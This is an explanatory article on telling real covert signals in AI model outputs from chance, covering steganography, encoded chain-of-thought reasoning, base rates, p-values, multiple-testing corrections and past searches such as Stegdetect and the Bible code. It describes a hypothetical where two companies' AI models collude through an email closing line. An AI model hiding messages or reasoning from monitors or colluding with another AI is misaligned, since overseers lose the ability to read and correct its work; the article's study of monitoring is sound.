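# Telling Hidden Signals from Noise in the Outputs of AI Models

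## What is a covert signal, and what is it to see one that is not there?

A covert signal is information placed in an AI model's text so that an intended reader can use it but a monitor does not notice it. A monitor is the person, program or model that inspects the text for hidden content. Developers rely on monitoring because the text a model produces while it works is one of the few records of how it reached a result. That record would be much less useful if models could use it to send each other hidden messages, or to reason in a form that no overseer can read.

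It is also easy to see a covert signal that is not there. Any long text contains many repetitions, odd words and coincidences, so a monitor looking for secret messages will find things that resemble them. Seeing meaningful connections in unrelated or random material is called apophenia. Telling a real signal from an imagined one first requires knowing how a language model produces text, because that process includes randomness by design.

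### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a score for every token on the list, given all the text so far. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i*, with score *z*ᵢ, is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. *T* is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even, so the decoder is more likely to pick a low-scoring token.

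*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example of a customer-service assistant with only four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. A decoder that always picks the most likely token will look up the order every time, but one that samples according to these probabilities will deny the request in about one run in fifty with the same prompt. Raising the temperature to 2 increases that share to about 8 per cent, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces it to about one in a thousand.

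Each token a model chooses becomes part of the text from which it computes the next, so one early difference can change everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a list of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only twenty tokens. Almost any particular long passage is therefore rare under ordinary sampling, and rarity by itself is not a sign of a message.

Two runs on one prompt can also differ for reasons other than sampling. At a temperature of zero, the decoder takes the most likely token each time, so the output should repeat exactly, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that an openly available model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first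 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause was that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. The problem is worse for models that reason at length before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into quite different lines of reasoning.

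A monitor who compared one of the eight "New York City" texts with the usual version would have found a real difference in wording, but that difference came from how many other people were using the server at the time.

### Messages, private reasoning and watermarks

Steganography hides the existence of a message inside an innocent-looking carrier, such as a text or an image. A carrier with nothing hidden in it is called a cover. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles the content of a message, but anyone can see that there is a message. In the standard story, from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons in 1984, two prisoners must plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. An encrypted letter would give them away, so they need one that looks like small talk.

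*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the strict form of the classical definition, in which a text with a message in it should be statistically indistinguishable from harmless text. It also distinguishes two ways a model could use such a text. In the first, a model embeds information that another model later decodes, as the prisoners do. The second is encoded reasoning, which takes place in the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The trace carries reasoning in a form that the model can use but a monitor cannot read. The same model writes the encoded text and reads it later in the trace.

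Whether a covert signal is a message to another reader or encoded reasoning affects what evidence one can hope to find. A message requires a code that both sides share and should change the recipient's behaviour, whereas encoded reasoning should change the model's own later work.

Researchers use the term "steganography" differently. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning as the same thing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) defines steganography more narrowly, requiring the trace to read as normal, coherent language on a seemingly unrelated subject, so a model that merely reuses words in a constructed language does not qualify. The narrower definition is more useful. A trace full of garbled words might contain encoded reasoning, but it would be poor steganography because anyone can see that something is wrong.

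A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's outputs so that someone with the right tool can later check where a text came from. It usually carries a single bit, marked or unmarked, and the developer doesn't need to keep its existence secret. It is unrelated to the model's goals, but it can still mislead a monitor who has not heard of it, because it is deliberate and ordinary readers cannot see it.

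### Seeing what is not there

The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word "apophenia" in 1958, in a study of how schizophrenia begins. He used it to mean an "unmotivated seeing of connections" together with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* explains that, in Conrad's account, the patient first goes through a period of suspense and dread, and the false meaning then comes as a revelation that brings relief.

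Psychologists now use the word for something that healthy people do all the time. In *Creative, yet not unique?* (2022), Rominger, Fink and colleagues showed 33 inkblots to 77 people with no history of psychiatric illness, for ten seconds each, and asked them to write down what object they saw, if any. On average, participants named an object for about 23 of the blots, and about nine of those were objects that nobody else had seen in the same blot. The task invites people to report objects, much as the job of a monitor invites reports of hidden signals.

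People also vary a good deal in how much pattern they see in random events, as *Connecting the dots* found using the results of coin tosses. *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception* (Müller and Hartmann, 2023) tested 723 participants and counted each illusory pattern as a false alarm, separately from a person's ability to see real patterns. The same method suits monitors, because a monitor who spots every real message may simply see messages everywhere.

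### Four explanations of one pattern

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to write emails to its suppliers, and the assistant nearly always closes with "Best wishes". A monitor reads a month of these emails and notices that six close with "Kind regards". All six went to the same supplier, shortly before it raised its prices.

It could be chance. The decoder samples the closing line like everything else, so "Kind regards" comes up now and then, and this month the six cases happened to cluster. If it is chance, next month's cases should fall elsewhere.

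A pattern could be an artifact, a real regularity in outputs that comes from training, serving or formatting and carries no message. For example, a model might close its emails to one supplier with "Kind regards" because long letters in its training data ended that way, and these emails are long because the contract is complicated. The pattern would then recur next month even though it carries no message.

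The closing could also have a meaning that anyone can read. The company's style guide might ask for "Kind regards" in letters about contract renewals, which is when prices change. The pattern the monitor found would then come from the style guide.

Finally, it could be a covert signal. The supplier also has an AI assistant, which takes "Kind regards" as a cue that the buyer will accept a higher price, and neither company knows about the arrangement.

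The six emails are identical in all four stories, so reading them more closely cannot settle which story is true. The stories differ in what the assistant writes when someone reruns the same prompts, in how it closes long emails to other suppliers, in the style guide, and in what the supplier's assistant does when someone changes the closing line before the email arrives.

Ruling out chance does not prove that a pattern is a message, though people who find patterns tend to treat it as proof. Two of the four explanations involve neither chance nor a message. In English, for example, the letter *q* is almost always followed by *u*. A statistician who knew nothing about spelling would correctly reject chance within a few pages, but the pattern would still contain no message. The outputs of language models are full of patterns of this kind, many of them less familiar than English spelling.

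Oddness is therefore a poor guide to whether text contains a hidden signal. Anwar and colleagues point out that strange text can be a harmless by-product of training, and that text with hidden content can look entirely normal. They reproduce a peculiar passage from the reasoning trace of o3, an OpenAI model, and say it is unclear whether the wording is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

### What a coin can teach about tests

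Statistical testing deals with the question of chance, and a coin is the easiest way to learn its basic vocabulary. Suppose someone tosses a coin eight times and gets eight heads. The null hypothesis is the explanation under test, usually that there is no effect. Here, it is that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Under that hypothesis, the probability of eight heads is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256, about 0.004.

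That number is the p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which set out the position of the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. Because the definition includes more extreme values, if the coin had come up heads seven times out of eight, the p-value would cover the eight ways of getting seven heads and the one way of getting eight, which makes 9 in 256, or about 0.035.

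The test becomes a detector if it flags any coin that gives seven or more heads in eight tosses. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that a detector flags, which for fair coins is the same 3.5 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of doctored cases that it flags, which is 81 per cent for coins that land heads nine times in ten. A stricter rule that flags only eight heads out of eight lowers the false positive rate to 0.4 per cent, but it also lowers the sensitivity to 43 per cent.

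Sensitivity also depends on the target. Against a more subtly doctored coin, one that lands heads six times in ten, the original rule has a sensitivity of about 11 per cent. For a detector of hidden messages, clean outputs correspond to fair coins and outputs with a message to doctored ones. A sensitivity figure for such a detector means little unless one knows which kind of hidden message the tester was trying to detect.

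The p-value and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both were 0.035 above. The p-value comes from one set of tosses, so nobody knows it until the tosses are done. The false positive rate is the share of fair coins that the rule would wrongly flag, and whoever sets the rule can fix that rate in advance.

### Why a p-value is not the probability that nothing is hidden

A p-value of 0.004 means that a fair coin would give a result at least this extreme 0.4 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 99.6 per cent chance that somebody has doctored the coin, because that chance also depends on where the coin came from. Suppose a coin from a shop till and a coin from a conjuror's pocket each give eight heads in a row. The p-value is 0.004 for both, yet most people would sensibly conclude that the till coin had a lucky streak and the conjuror's coin is a fake.

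The calculation assumes that the coin is fair, so it cannot give the probability that it is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, call the common reading "completely backwards" for this reason. To work out how likely the coin is to be doctored, one also needs to know how common doctored coins are where this one came from (the base rate) and how often a doctored coin would give such a result.

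Experts make this mistake too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians, statisticians and teachers of research methods. They found misunderstandings in every group, and a common one was reading the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis. Many well-trained readers will therefore take a report that some pattern in a model's output has "p < 0.01" as near-proof of a message.

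A p-value tests the entire set of assumptions behind it, as Greenland and colleagues stress, so a very small one does not identify which assumption failed. With the eight heads, the coin might be doctored, but the person tossing it might also be controlling how it lands, or might have tossed it many times and reported only the best eight. For the six emails, a tiny p-value would count against the idea that the assistant picks its closing lines at random, but the training data, the style guide and the secret arrangement with the supplier would all remain possible explanations.

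A large p-value does not show that a text has no hidden signal either. Four heads in eight tosses fits a fair coin very well, but it fits a coin that lands heads 60% of the time almost as well. By its classical definition, steganography aims to produce text that no statistical test can distinguish from text without a hidden message.

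## How many flagged outputs would contain a real message?

The probability that a flagged text contains a message can be calculated from the base rate *b* (the share of all inspected outputs that contain a hidden message), the detector's sensitivity *s*, and its false positive rate *f*. A p-value alone cannot give this probability.

Suppose a monitor inspects *N* outputs. Of these, *bN* contain a message, and the detector flags a share *s* of them, which makes *bsN* true flags. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* outputs are clean, and the detector flags a share *f* of those, which adds (1 − *b*)*fN* false flags. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels *N* and gives the share of flags that are real:

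*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Bayes' theorem gives the share of flagged outputs that contain a real message. Suppose a company inspects one million outputs, ten of which contain a hidden message. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, so it flags nine of the ten messages and about 10,000 of the 999,990 clean outputs. About one in 1,100 flagged outputs therefore contains a real message.

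Better sensitivity would hardly help, since a detector that never missed a message would add just one more true flag. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For half the flags to be real, only nine can be false, so *f* must fall to 9 in 999,990, or about 0.0009 per cent, which is less than a thousandth of the rate the company started with.

The table gives the share of flags that are real for a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity.

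| False positive rate | Base rate 1 in 100,000 | Base rate 1 in 1,000 | Base rate 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 8% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 47% | 99% | 99.99% |

A flag is evidence of a message even in the worst case in the table. It multiplies the odds of a message by *s*/*f*, which is 90 for the company's detector, and so raises them from 1:99,999 to about 1:1,111. A message is still unlikely because the starting odds were so low. A second detector with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 90 again, to about 1:12, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently. If both react to the same odd formatting, the second flag adds very little evidence.

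### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99 per cent of sick people and 99 per cent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

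The paper was mainly about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. The base rate is then 20 in a million. If the software catches every trace and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches a more realistic 70 per cent of traces, 58 per cent are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms are real even if the software catches every trace, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

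Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for such a system is its ability to suppress false alarms, and doubted that existing methods could achieve a low enough false alarm rate. Faster computers would make the problem worse, because they would produce more log entries without a matching increase in break-ins. The same could easily happen with AI models, whose harmless output keeps growing.

Axelsson's base rate was an assumption, as the paper acknowledges. For covert signals in the outputs of AI models, the base rate is unknown and could be zero, in which case every flag is false however good the detector is. Sensitivity is also hard to measure. OpenAI monitors its agents for misbehaviour in general, and the trade publication SecurityBrief reported that the company cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in real traffic. It is therefore better to calculate the share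 of flags that are real for several base rates, as in the table.

### A search of two million pictures

The best-documented large-scale search for hidden messages covered images. In February 2001 *USA Today* reported that terrorists were hiding messages in images on the internet, and *Wired News* said this was happening on the shopping sites eBay and Amazon. Neither gave checkable evidence. Two computer scientists at the University of Michigan, Provos and Honeyman, ran their own search and reported the results that August in *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (2001).

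Their detector, Stegdetect, relies on a chi-square test, a standard way to compare observed counts with expected ones. The JPEG format stores a picture as a list of whole numbers, and the hiding programs that Stegdetect looks for overwrite the last binary digit of many of them. That turns a 2 into a 3, or a 3 into a 2, so the two values form a pair. In an ordinary photograph, one value of a pair is usually more common than the other. An encrypted message contains about as many ones as zeros, so writing it into the picture makes the two counts more equal. For each pair, the test takes the difference between the count of one value and the average of the pair's two counts, squares it and divides by that average, then adds up the results for all pairs. A small total means that the counts within pairs are unusually close, which suggests a hidden message.

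Provos and Honeyman converted this total into what they called the "probability of embedding". It is a p-value, but an unusual one, because the hypothesis being tested is that the pairs are even, as a message would make them. A value near 100 per cent means only that the picture looks like one with a message in it. Some clean pictures look like that too, so Provos and Honeyman treated a flag as a reason to look further.

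The researchers downloaded more than two million images linked to eBay auctions, and Stegdetect flagged about 17,000 of them, or roughly 0.85 per cent, though they report it as over 1 per cent. About 15,000 of the flags were for one hiding program, JPHide, which protects its messages with a password. The researchers therefore ran a dictionary attack, which tries one word after another as the password, on all 15,000 images. About 60 computers together tried some 200,000 words a second, checking each guess against data that JPHide stores with each message.

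The researchers found no messages, though their attack did recover the passwords of test images they had planted. Most of the other 2,000 flags were for an older version of a program called OutGuess. The attack was useless on those images because a large dictionary produced candidate passwords for every one.

### Why the detector worked on one camera and failed on the web

Before the search, Provos and Honeyman had run Stegdetect on about 1,500 photographs from a Fuji digital camera and found no false positives. If the detector had flagged camera photographs at a rate of 1 per cent, the probability of no flags in 1,500 would have been about one in three and a half million, so luck does not plausibly explain the difference.

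The test photographs came straight from one camera at high quality, whereas many images on the web were of very low quality. Stegdetect also wrongly flagged particular kinds of picture, such as a drawing and a painting with a plain background. In both, a graph of the test results across different parts of the image lacked the pattern a real message would have produced. Provos and Honeyman took the many JPHide flags as a sign that their test for JPHide needed improvement.

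Later tests of the same software also gave very different rates for different collections. Khalind, Hernandez-Castro and Aziz (2013), in *A study on the false positive ratio of Stegdetect*, ran a newer version on 40,303 images from Google and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, which they assumed to be almost all clean. At the default setting, it flagged about 9 per cent of the Google images and 13 per cent of the pet pictures. At one setting, it cleared 4,942 of 12,500 cat pictures but only 4,421 of 12,500 dog pictures. That gap is far too large for chance, and hidden messages presumably don't explain it. Khalind and colleagues suspected that someone had processed the pictures before publishing them, which would mean the processing caused the flags.

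A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the kind of material it examines. A developer who measures the rate on short English answers learns little about how often the detector will wrongly flag computer code or a long reasoning trace.

### Three explanations for finding nothing

Provos and Honeyman offered three explanations for their result. There might be no significant use of steganography on the internet. People might be using only programs that Stegdetect could not detect. Or everyone who used a detectable program might have chosen a password not in the dictionary.

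They thought the most likely explanation for finding no hidden messages was that there were none. Users' caution could explain the result only if every user had been careful. An earlier study had found that nearly a quarter of passwords could be guessed, so a large group of users should have included some with weak passwords. Some would surely also have used the popular programs that Stegdetect could detect, even if most preferred better ones.

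This is a good argument against hidden messages being common on eBay, but a much weaker one against a small group whose members all follow the same careful instructions, which is roughly what the newspapers described. In tests, Stegdetect also missed 15 to 60 per cent of the messages hidden with JPHide and about 60 per cent of those hidden with the old version of OutGuess, and it could not detect the latest OutGuess at all.

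The researchers then turned to USENET, a network of discussion groups older than the web. In December 2001, Provos announced the results for one million images from its archive in *Stegdetect 0.4 released and results from USENET search available* (Provos, 2001). Stegdetect flagged about 20,000 images, and guessing passwords from a larger dictionary of 1.8 million words and phrases again revealed no message. Reinhold (2001) doubted, in a reply on the same mailing list, that failed password guesses showed much. Provos responded by citing a newspaper report with a very different figure.

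### The company that found messages everywhere

In the *New York Times* article *Veiled Messages of Terrorists May Lurk in Cyberspace*, Kolata (2001) quoted Chet Hosmer, chief executive of WetStone Technologies, which worked on steganography under contract to the US Air Force. Hosmer said that his company had scanned millions of pictures on auction and pornography sites, and that about 0.6 per cent of them contained hidden messages. The messages on eBay were encrypted and unreadable, and the company had not decided whether to reveal all the sites where it had found messages.

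That figure is suspiciously close to the 0.85 per cent that Stegdetect flagged on eBay. Provos and Honeyman regarded their flags as mostly false alarms, while Hosmer presented his as messages. Nobody could read the supposed messages, so they could have been well-encrypted text, which looks like random digits, or false alarms, which would look much the same. Hosmer also said that some photographs turned up repeatedly with different messages. A photograph that triggers a false alarm once may well trigger another when a different seller posts a copy.

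If the 0.6 per cent rate had been right, two million eBay images would have contained about 12,000 messages. Reinhold had doubts about the password guessing, but he could not imagine any group producing that many messages.

In July 2002, Hosmer gave much lower figures to the online magazine *Salon*. Manjoo (2002), in *The case of the missing code*, reported him as saying that about one eBay picture in 100,000 looked suspicious, and that the company believed only one in 15 to 20 million contained a hidden message. Minar (2002), in *Maybe no stego on eBay afterall*, compared the two claims, asked which was true, and complained that WetStone had given no examples for either. The earlier claim covered pornography sites as well as auctions, but that can hardly explain a difference of about 100,000 times.

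More than 99 per cent of the pictures WetStone found suspicious were false alarms, according to Hosmer's later figures. Those figures also agree with the Michigan result, because if only one image in 15 to 20 million contains a message, a search of two million would most likely find none.

The lower rate also made another story hard to believe. *USA Today* had just reported that al-Qaeda operatives were sending hundreds of hidden messages through eBay. Manjoo worked out that, at WetStone's rate, finding even 100 messages would mean searching between one and two billion images, but eBay had hosted fewer than half a billion listings since the attacks of September 2001. But Manjoo pointed out that the government might have had a better detector, or information about where to look.

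Knowing where to look raises the base rate, which helps as much as a better detector does, but it may still not be enough. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* considers an investigator who seizes a suspect's computer and finds thousands of pictures and software for hiding messages. If one picture in a thousand contains a message, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the formula shows that just under 2 per cent of the flagged pictures would contain a message.

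### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which the detector flags an output. With a lower threshold, the detector flags more outputs that contain messages, but also more clean ones. When Khalind and colleagues moved Stegdetect's sensitivity setting from one end of its range to the other, the share of Google images it flagged rose from 1 to 62 per cent.

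The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *M* be the loss from missing a message and *F* the loss from acting on a clean output. If the probability of a message is *p*, the average loss is *pM* from ignoring the output and (1 − *p*)*F* from acting on it. Acting is better when *pM* is larger, which happens when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). In the example of one million outputs, a flagged output has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of containing a message, so it is worth following up if missing a message is at least 1,100 times as bad as a wasted check.

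If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 10,000 flags would take about 1,670 hours, or 185 hours for each real message. That would clearly be worth the time if the message was a plan for a bombing. A former French defence official told Kolata that men who plotted to blow up the US embassy in Paris had instructions to communicate through pictures posted on the internet, so the worry had some basis. People who favour precaution add that a good hiding method leaves little evidence, and that waiting for proof could mean waiting until after an attack. Hosmer wanted websites to scan every picture that users posted. He admitted that this would benefit his company, but said there was no other way to police hidden messages.

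Sceptics can accept the formula but dispute its inputs. With the same detector but a base rate of one in 15 to 20 million, finding each real message would take some 15 to 20 years of full-time checking, and the message might be a hobbyist's joke. Besides taking ten minutes of a reviewer's time, a false alarm can lead to the investigation of an innocent person or cause an owner to shut down a useful system for no reason. eBay rejected Hosmer's proposal because it expected the scans to harm the site as a whole. A precautionary argument with no limit on *M* would justify flagging everything, which is the same as having no detector.

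Fewer false alarms can mean fewer missed messages, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose the company's reviewers can check only 500 of their 10,000 flags. If they choose the 500 at random, they will probably find none of the nine real messages. A stricter threshold might reduce the sensitivity to 40 per cent and the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent. The detector would then raise only about 104 flags, and the reviewers could check them all and find four real messages. In *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, Levecque, Klein and colleagues first fix a false positive rate, which can be very small, and then make detection as accurate as they can at that rate.

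One detector can also have more than one threshold, because some responses to a flag are more serious than others. Rerunning a prompt to see whether a strange phrase comes back takes almost no effort, so a weak flag is reason enough to do it. But a flag that is wrong 1,100 times for every time it is right cannot justify accusing a supplier of running an AI that colludes with the buyer's AI.

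## How many patterns does a search try before it finds one?

A false positive rate describes one test of one output. People who look for hidden messages usually run many tests, often without realizing it, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Take acrostics, in which the first letters of successive sentences spell a word. Suppose a monitor writes down the first letters of 1,000 sentences from an AI model and looks for any of 4,000 four-letter words. A word can start at 997 places, so the monitor makes 997 × 4,000 comparisons, or nearly four million. If the letters are random and equally common, a particular word appears at a particular place with probability 1/26⁴, which is 1 in 456,976. The expected number of words is therefore

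997 × 4,000 / 26⁴ ≈ 8.7

The monitor should expect to find about nine words in text that hides nothing, and about 17 after also reading the letters backwards. If 50 of the 4,000 words are alarming ones like "bomb", the chance that at least one of those appears is about one in ten.

The chance is much smaller, about 1 in 460, for a single word the monitor picked beforehand. Finding "help" is therefore fairly good evidence against coincidence if someone had told the monitor to look for "help", but almost worthless if the monitor was looking for any word.

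### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a monitor runs *m* independent tests on clean outputs, each with a false positive rate of α. One test gives no false alarm with probability 1 − α, and all *m* give none with probability (1 − α)^*m*. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)^*m*

At an α of 5 per cent, this comes to 64 per cent for 20 tests and 99.4 per cent for 100.

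The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall limit of 5 per cent, a result counts only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false positive is at most 20 × 0.0025, or 5 per cent. This holds even if the tests are not independent.

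The correction makes each test less sensitive. For the acrostic search, it sets a threshold of about 1 in 80 million. A particular four-letter word has a 1 in 456,976 chance of appearing at a given place, so it cannot meet that threshold, and neither can a five-letter word. A word needs at least six letters (a chance of 1 in 309 million) to stand out from a search of that size.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. It tolerates some false positives but limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among all the results that the monitor reports. To keep this rate at 5 per cent, the monitor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold of 5 per cent times its rank, divided by the number of tests. The monitor then finds the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold, and reports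 that result and every result above it. With ten tests, the procedure might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.035 | No | No |
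| 8 | 0.410 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.050 | No | No |

The monitor reports five results, including the third, which misses its own threshold. The monitor would report only the first two with the Bonferroni correction, and six with no correction.

The thresholds are based on how many small p-values chance alone would produce. If all ten outputs were clean, we would expect 10 × 0.021 = 0.21 p-values of 0.021 or less. The monitor found five, so chance probably accounts for about 0.21/5, or 4 per cent, of them. Including the sixth result would raise that estimate to nearly 7 per cent.

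If none of the outputs hides anything, every reported result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting anything. The procedure keeps that chance at 5 per cent too, which is useful for covert signals because their base rate may be zero. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positively related ones. The procedure is sensible for choosing which outputs to examine more closely, but an accusation needs a stricter correction, closer to Bonferroni.

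### When the tests overlap

Tests on the same text are rarely independent. Long sentences tend to have more commas, for example, so a test of sentence length and a test of commas will often raise false alarms together. The Bonferroni correction still works but is stricter than necessary. If a monitor ran the same test 200 times on the same text, it would divide α by 200 although there was only one chance of error.

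A permutation test on the largest statistic deals with this. In the earlier example, a company's AI assistant wrote "Kind regards" to a supplier shortly before a price rise. Suppose the monitor now has 80 emails, 40 of them from just before a price rise, and compares the two groups on 200 features such as closing lines, punctuation and length. The monitor puts the 200 differences on a common scale and records the largest. It then shuffles the labels, so that a random 40 emails count as the ones before a price rise, recalculates all 200 differences and again records the largest. After 999 shuffles, the monitor has 1,000 values, including the one from the real labels. If that one is the tenth largest, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

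Each shuffle repeats the whole search, so the p-value accounts for the number of features. It also accounts for their overlap, because each email keeps its own commas and sentence lengths when the labels are shuffled. The method assumes that, without any link to prices, each label was equally likely to belong to any email. Replies in one email thread often share a closing line, so the monitor would need to shuffle labels between threads rather than between single emails.

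### Tests that nobody counts

To make any of these corrections, the monitor must know which tests were part of the search. In the original story, the monitor didn't set out to test closing lines, and could as easily have noticed a greeting, an exclamation mark or a misspelt name. The pattern could have involved any supplier, and a late delivery would have seemed as meaningful as a price rise. With 20 features, 30 suppliers and five kinds of event, the monitor might have reported any of 3,000 coincidences. The monitor calculated only one p-value, but 3,000 would be a better value for *m*.

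The choice of text can hide tests in the same way. A monitor who finds nothing in January's emails and moves on to February's has run two tests, even if the report mentions only February. Someone who stops reading right after a cluster of odd closings has chosen the moment when the pattern looks strongest. If the monitor can also freely choose a code for reading the text, there are even more possible patterns to try.

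Choices like these can produce extremely small p-values, even when researchers seem to have taken every precaution. The best example is a long dispute over the Book of Genesis.

### The Bible code

An equidistant letter sequence is a word spelled by letters at equal intervals in a text, such as every 50th letter, ignoring spaces. Rabbi Weissmandel found striking examples in the Hebrew Bible several decades before anyone tested them statistically. Any long text contains many such words, and related ones sometimes lie close together when one writes the text in a spiral around a cylinder.

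*Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, 1994) tested whether related words, spelled out by evenly spaced letters, appear close together in Genesis more often than expected by chance. It paired the names of famous rabbis with the Hebrew day and month of their birth or death. The rabbis lived long after Genesis was written, so no human author could have put the dates there.

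They took the rabbis from an encyclopedia. Their first list had 34 rabbis whose entries were at least three columns long. After the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a new experiment on new people, they made a second list of 32 rabbis whose entries were between one and a half and three columns long. Each rabbi had up to 11 names, counting nicknames and acronyms, so the second list produced about 300 pairs of words.

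To measure how close two words were, the researchers compared the evenly spaced versions with up to 124 slightly uneven ones, in which the last three gaps were up to two letters too long or too short. A pair scored well if few of the uneven versions were as close. They combined the scores into four overall measures and then ran a permutation test, giving the rabbis one another's dates at random 999,999 times and recalculating the measures each time. On the best measure, three of the random matchings beat the true one, which ranked fourth in a million. Because they had used four measures, they applied the Bonferroni correction, multiplying 0.000004 by four to get 0.000016, or 1 in 62,500.

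Witztum and his co-authors also tried the same names and dates on six control texts, including the Book of Isaiah, shuffled versions of Genesis and the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*. None gave a notable result. They concluded that the closeness of related words in Genesis was not due to chance.

The study used a fresh sample, a permutation test, a correction for multiple comparisons and control texts, which is more than most claims about hidden messages have. Robert Kass, the editor of *Statistical Science*, later wrote that none of the reviewers believed the result but they could not find the flaw. He published the paper as "a challenging puzzle", and many people outside statistics took its publication as scientific approval. Michael Drosnin's bestseller *The Bible Code* reprinted the paper in full.

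### How the choice of names could produce the result

Five years later, four critics replied in the same journal with *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999). They found some fault with the permutation test itself. Whatever the text, the true matching of rabbis and dates produced more pairs of words than about 98 per cent of the random matchings, so the test did not compare them on equal terms. The test that Diaconis had actually proposed gave results hundreds of times weaker. But the critics did not think that this alone explained the result, and they objected mainly to the names.

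Hebrew writers refer to a famous rabbi by many appellations, with several spellings, and the original study used fewer than half of those available. The researchers said that Shlomo Havlin, a bibliographer at Bar-Ilan University, had prepared the list. Havlin later said that he had relied partly on scholarly intuition and might decide some cases differently if he did it again. A few of these decisions greatly affected the result. Including one of the 102 appellations made it ten times stronger, and removing the four rabbis who contributed most weakened its significance from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

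To show that there was enough freedom to produce such a result, Bar-Natan and McKay (1997), in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in Tolstoy's "War and Peace"*, deliberately made a list that would succeed in the novel. They kept 83 of the appellations, removed 20 and added 29, often just replacing one accepted spelling with another. With their list, the opening of *War and Peace*, which the original researchers had used as a control, gave a significance of one in a million, while Genesis gave nothing of interest.

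This proved only that someone could have tuned the data. For evidence that someone had, McKay and his co-authors looked at other choices in the study. There are at least eight ways to write a Hebrew date, and the original researchers had used three. Each of the three worked well on at least one of the two lists of rabbis, while the other five failed on both. The critics also tried dozens of small changes to the formula for closeness, and most weakened the result.

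An extreme result that was partly luck tends to weaken when somebody varies the test, as the critics acknowledged. A real code would give no particular reason to expect this, so the weakening counts against a real code even if nobody tuned anything. The critics sensibly declined to put a number on this evidence, because the changes were not independent and some were less arbitrary than others.

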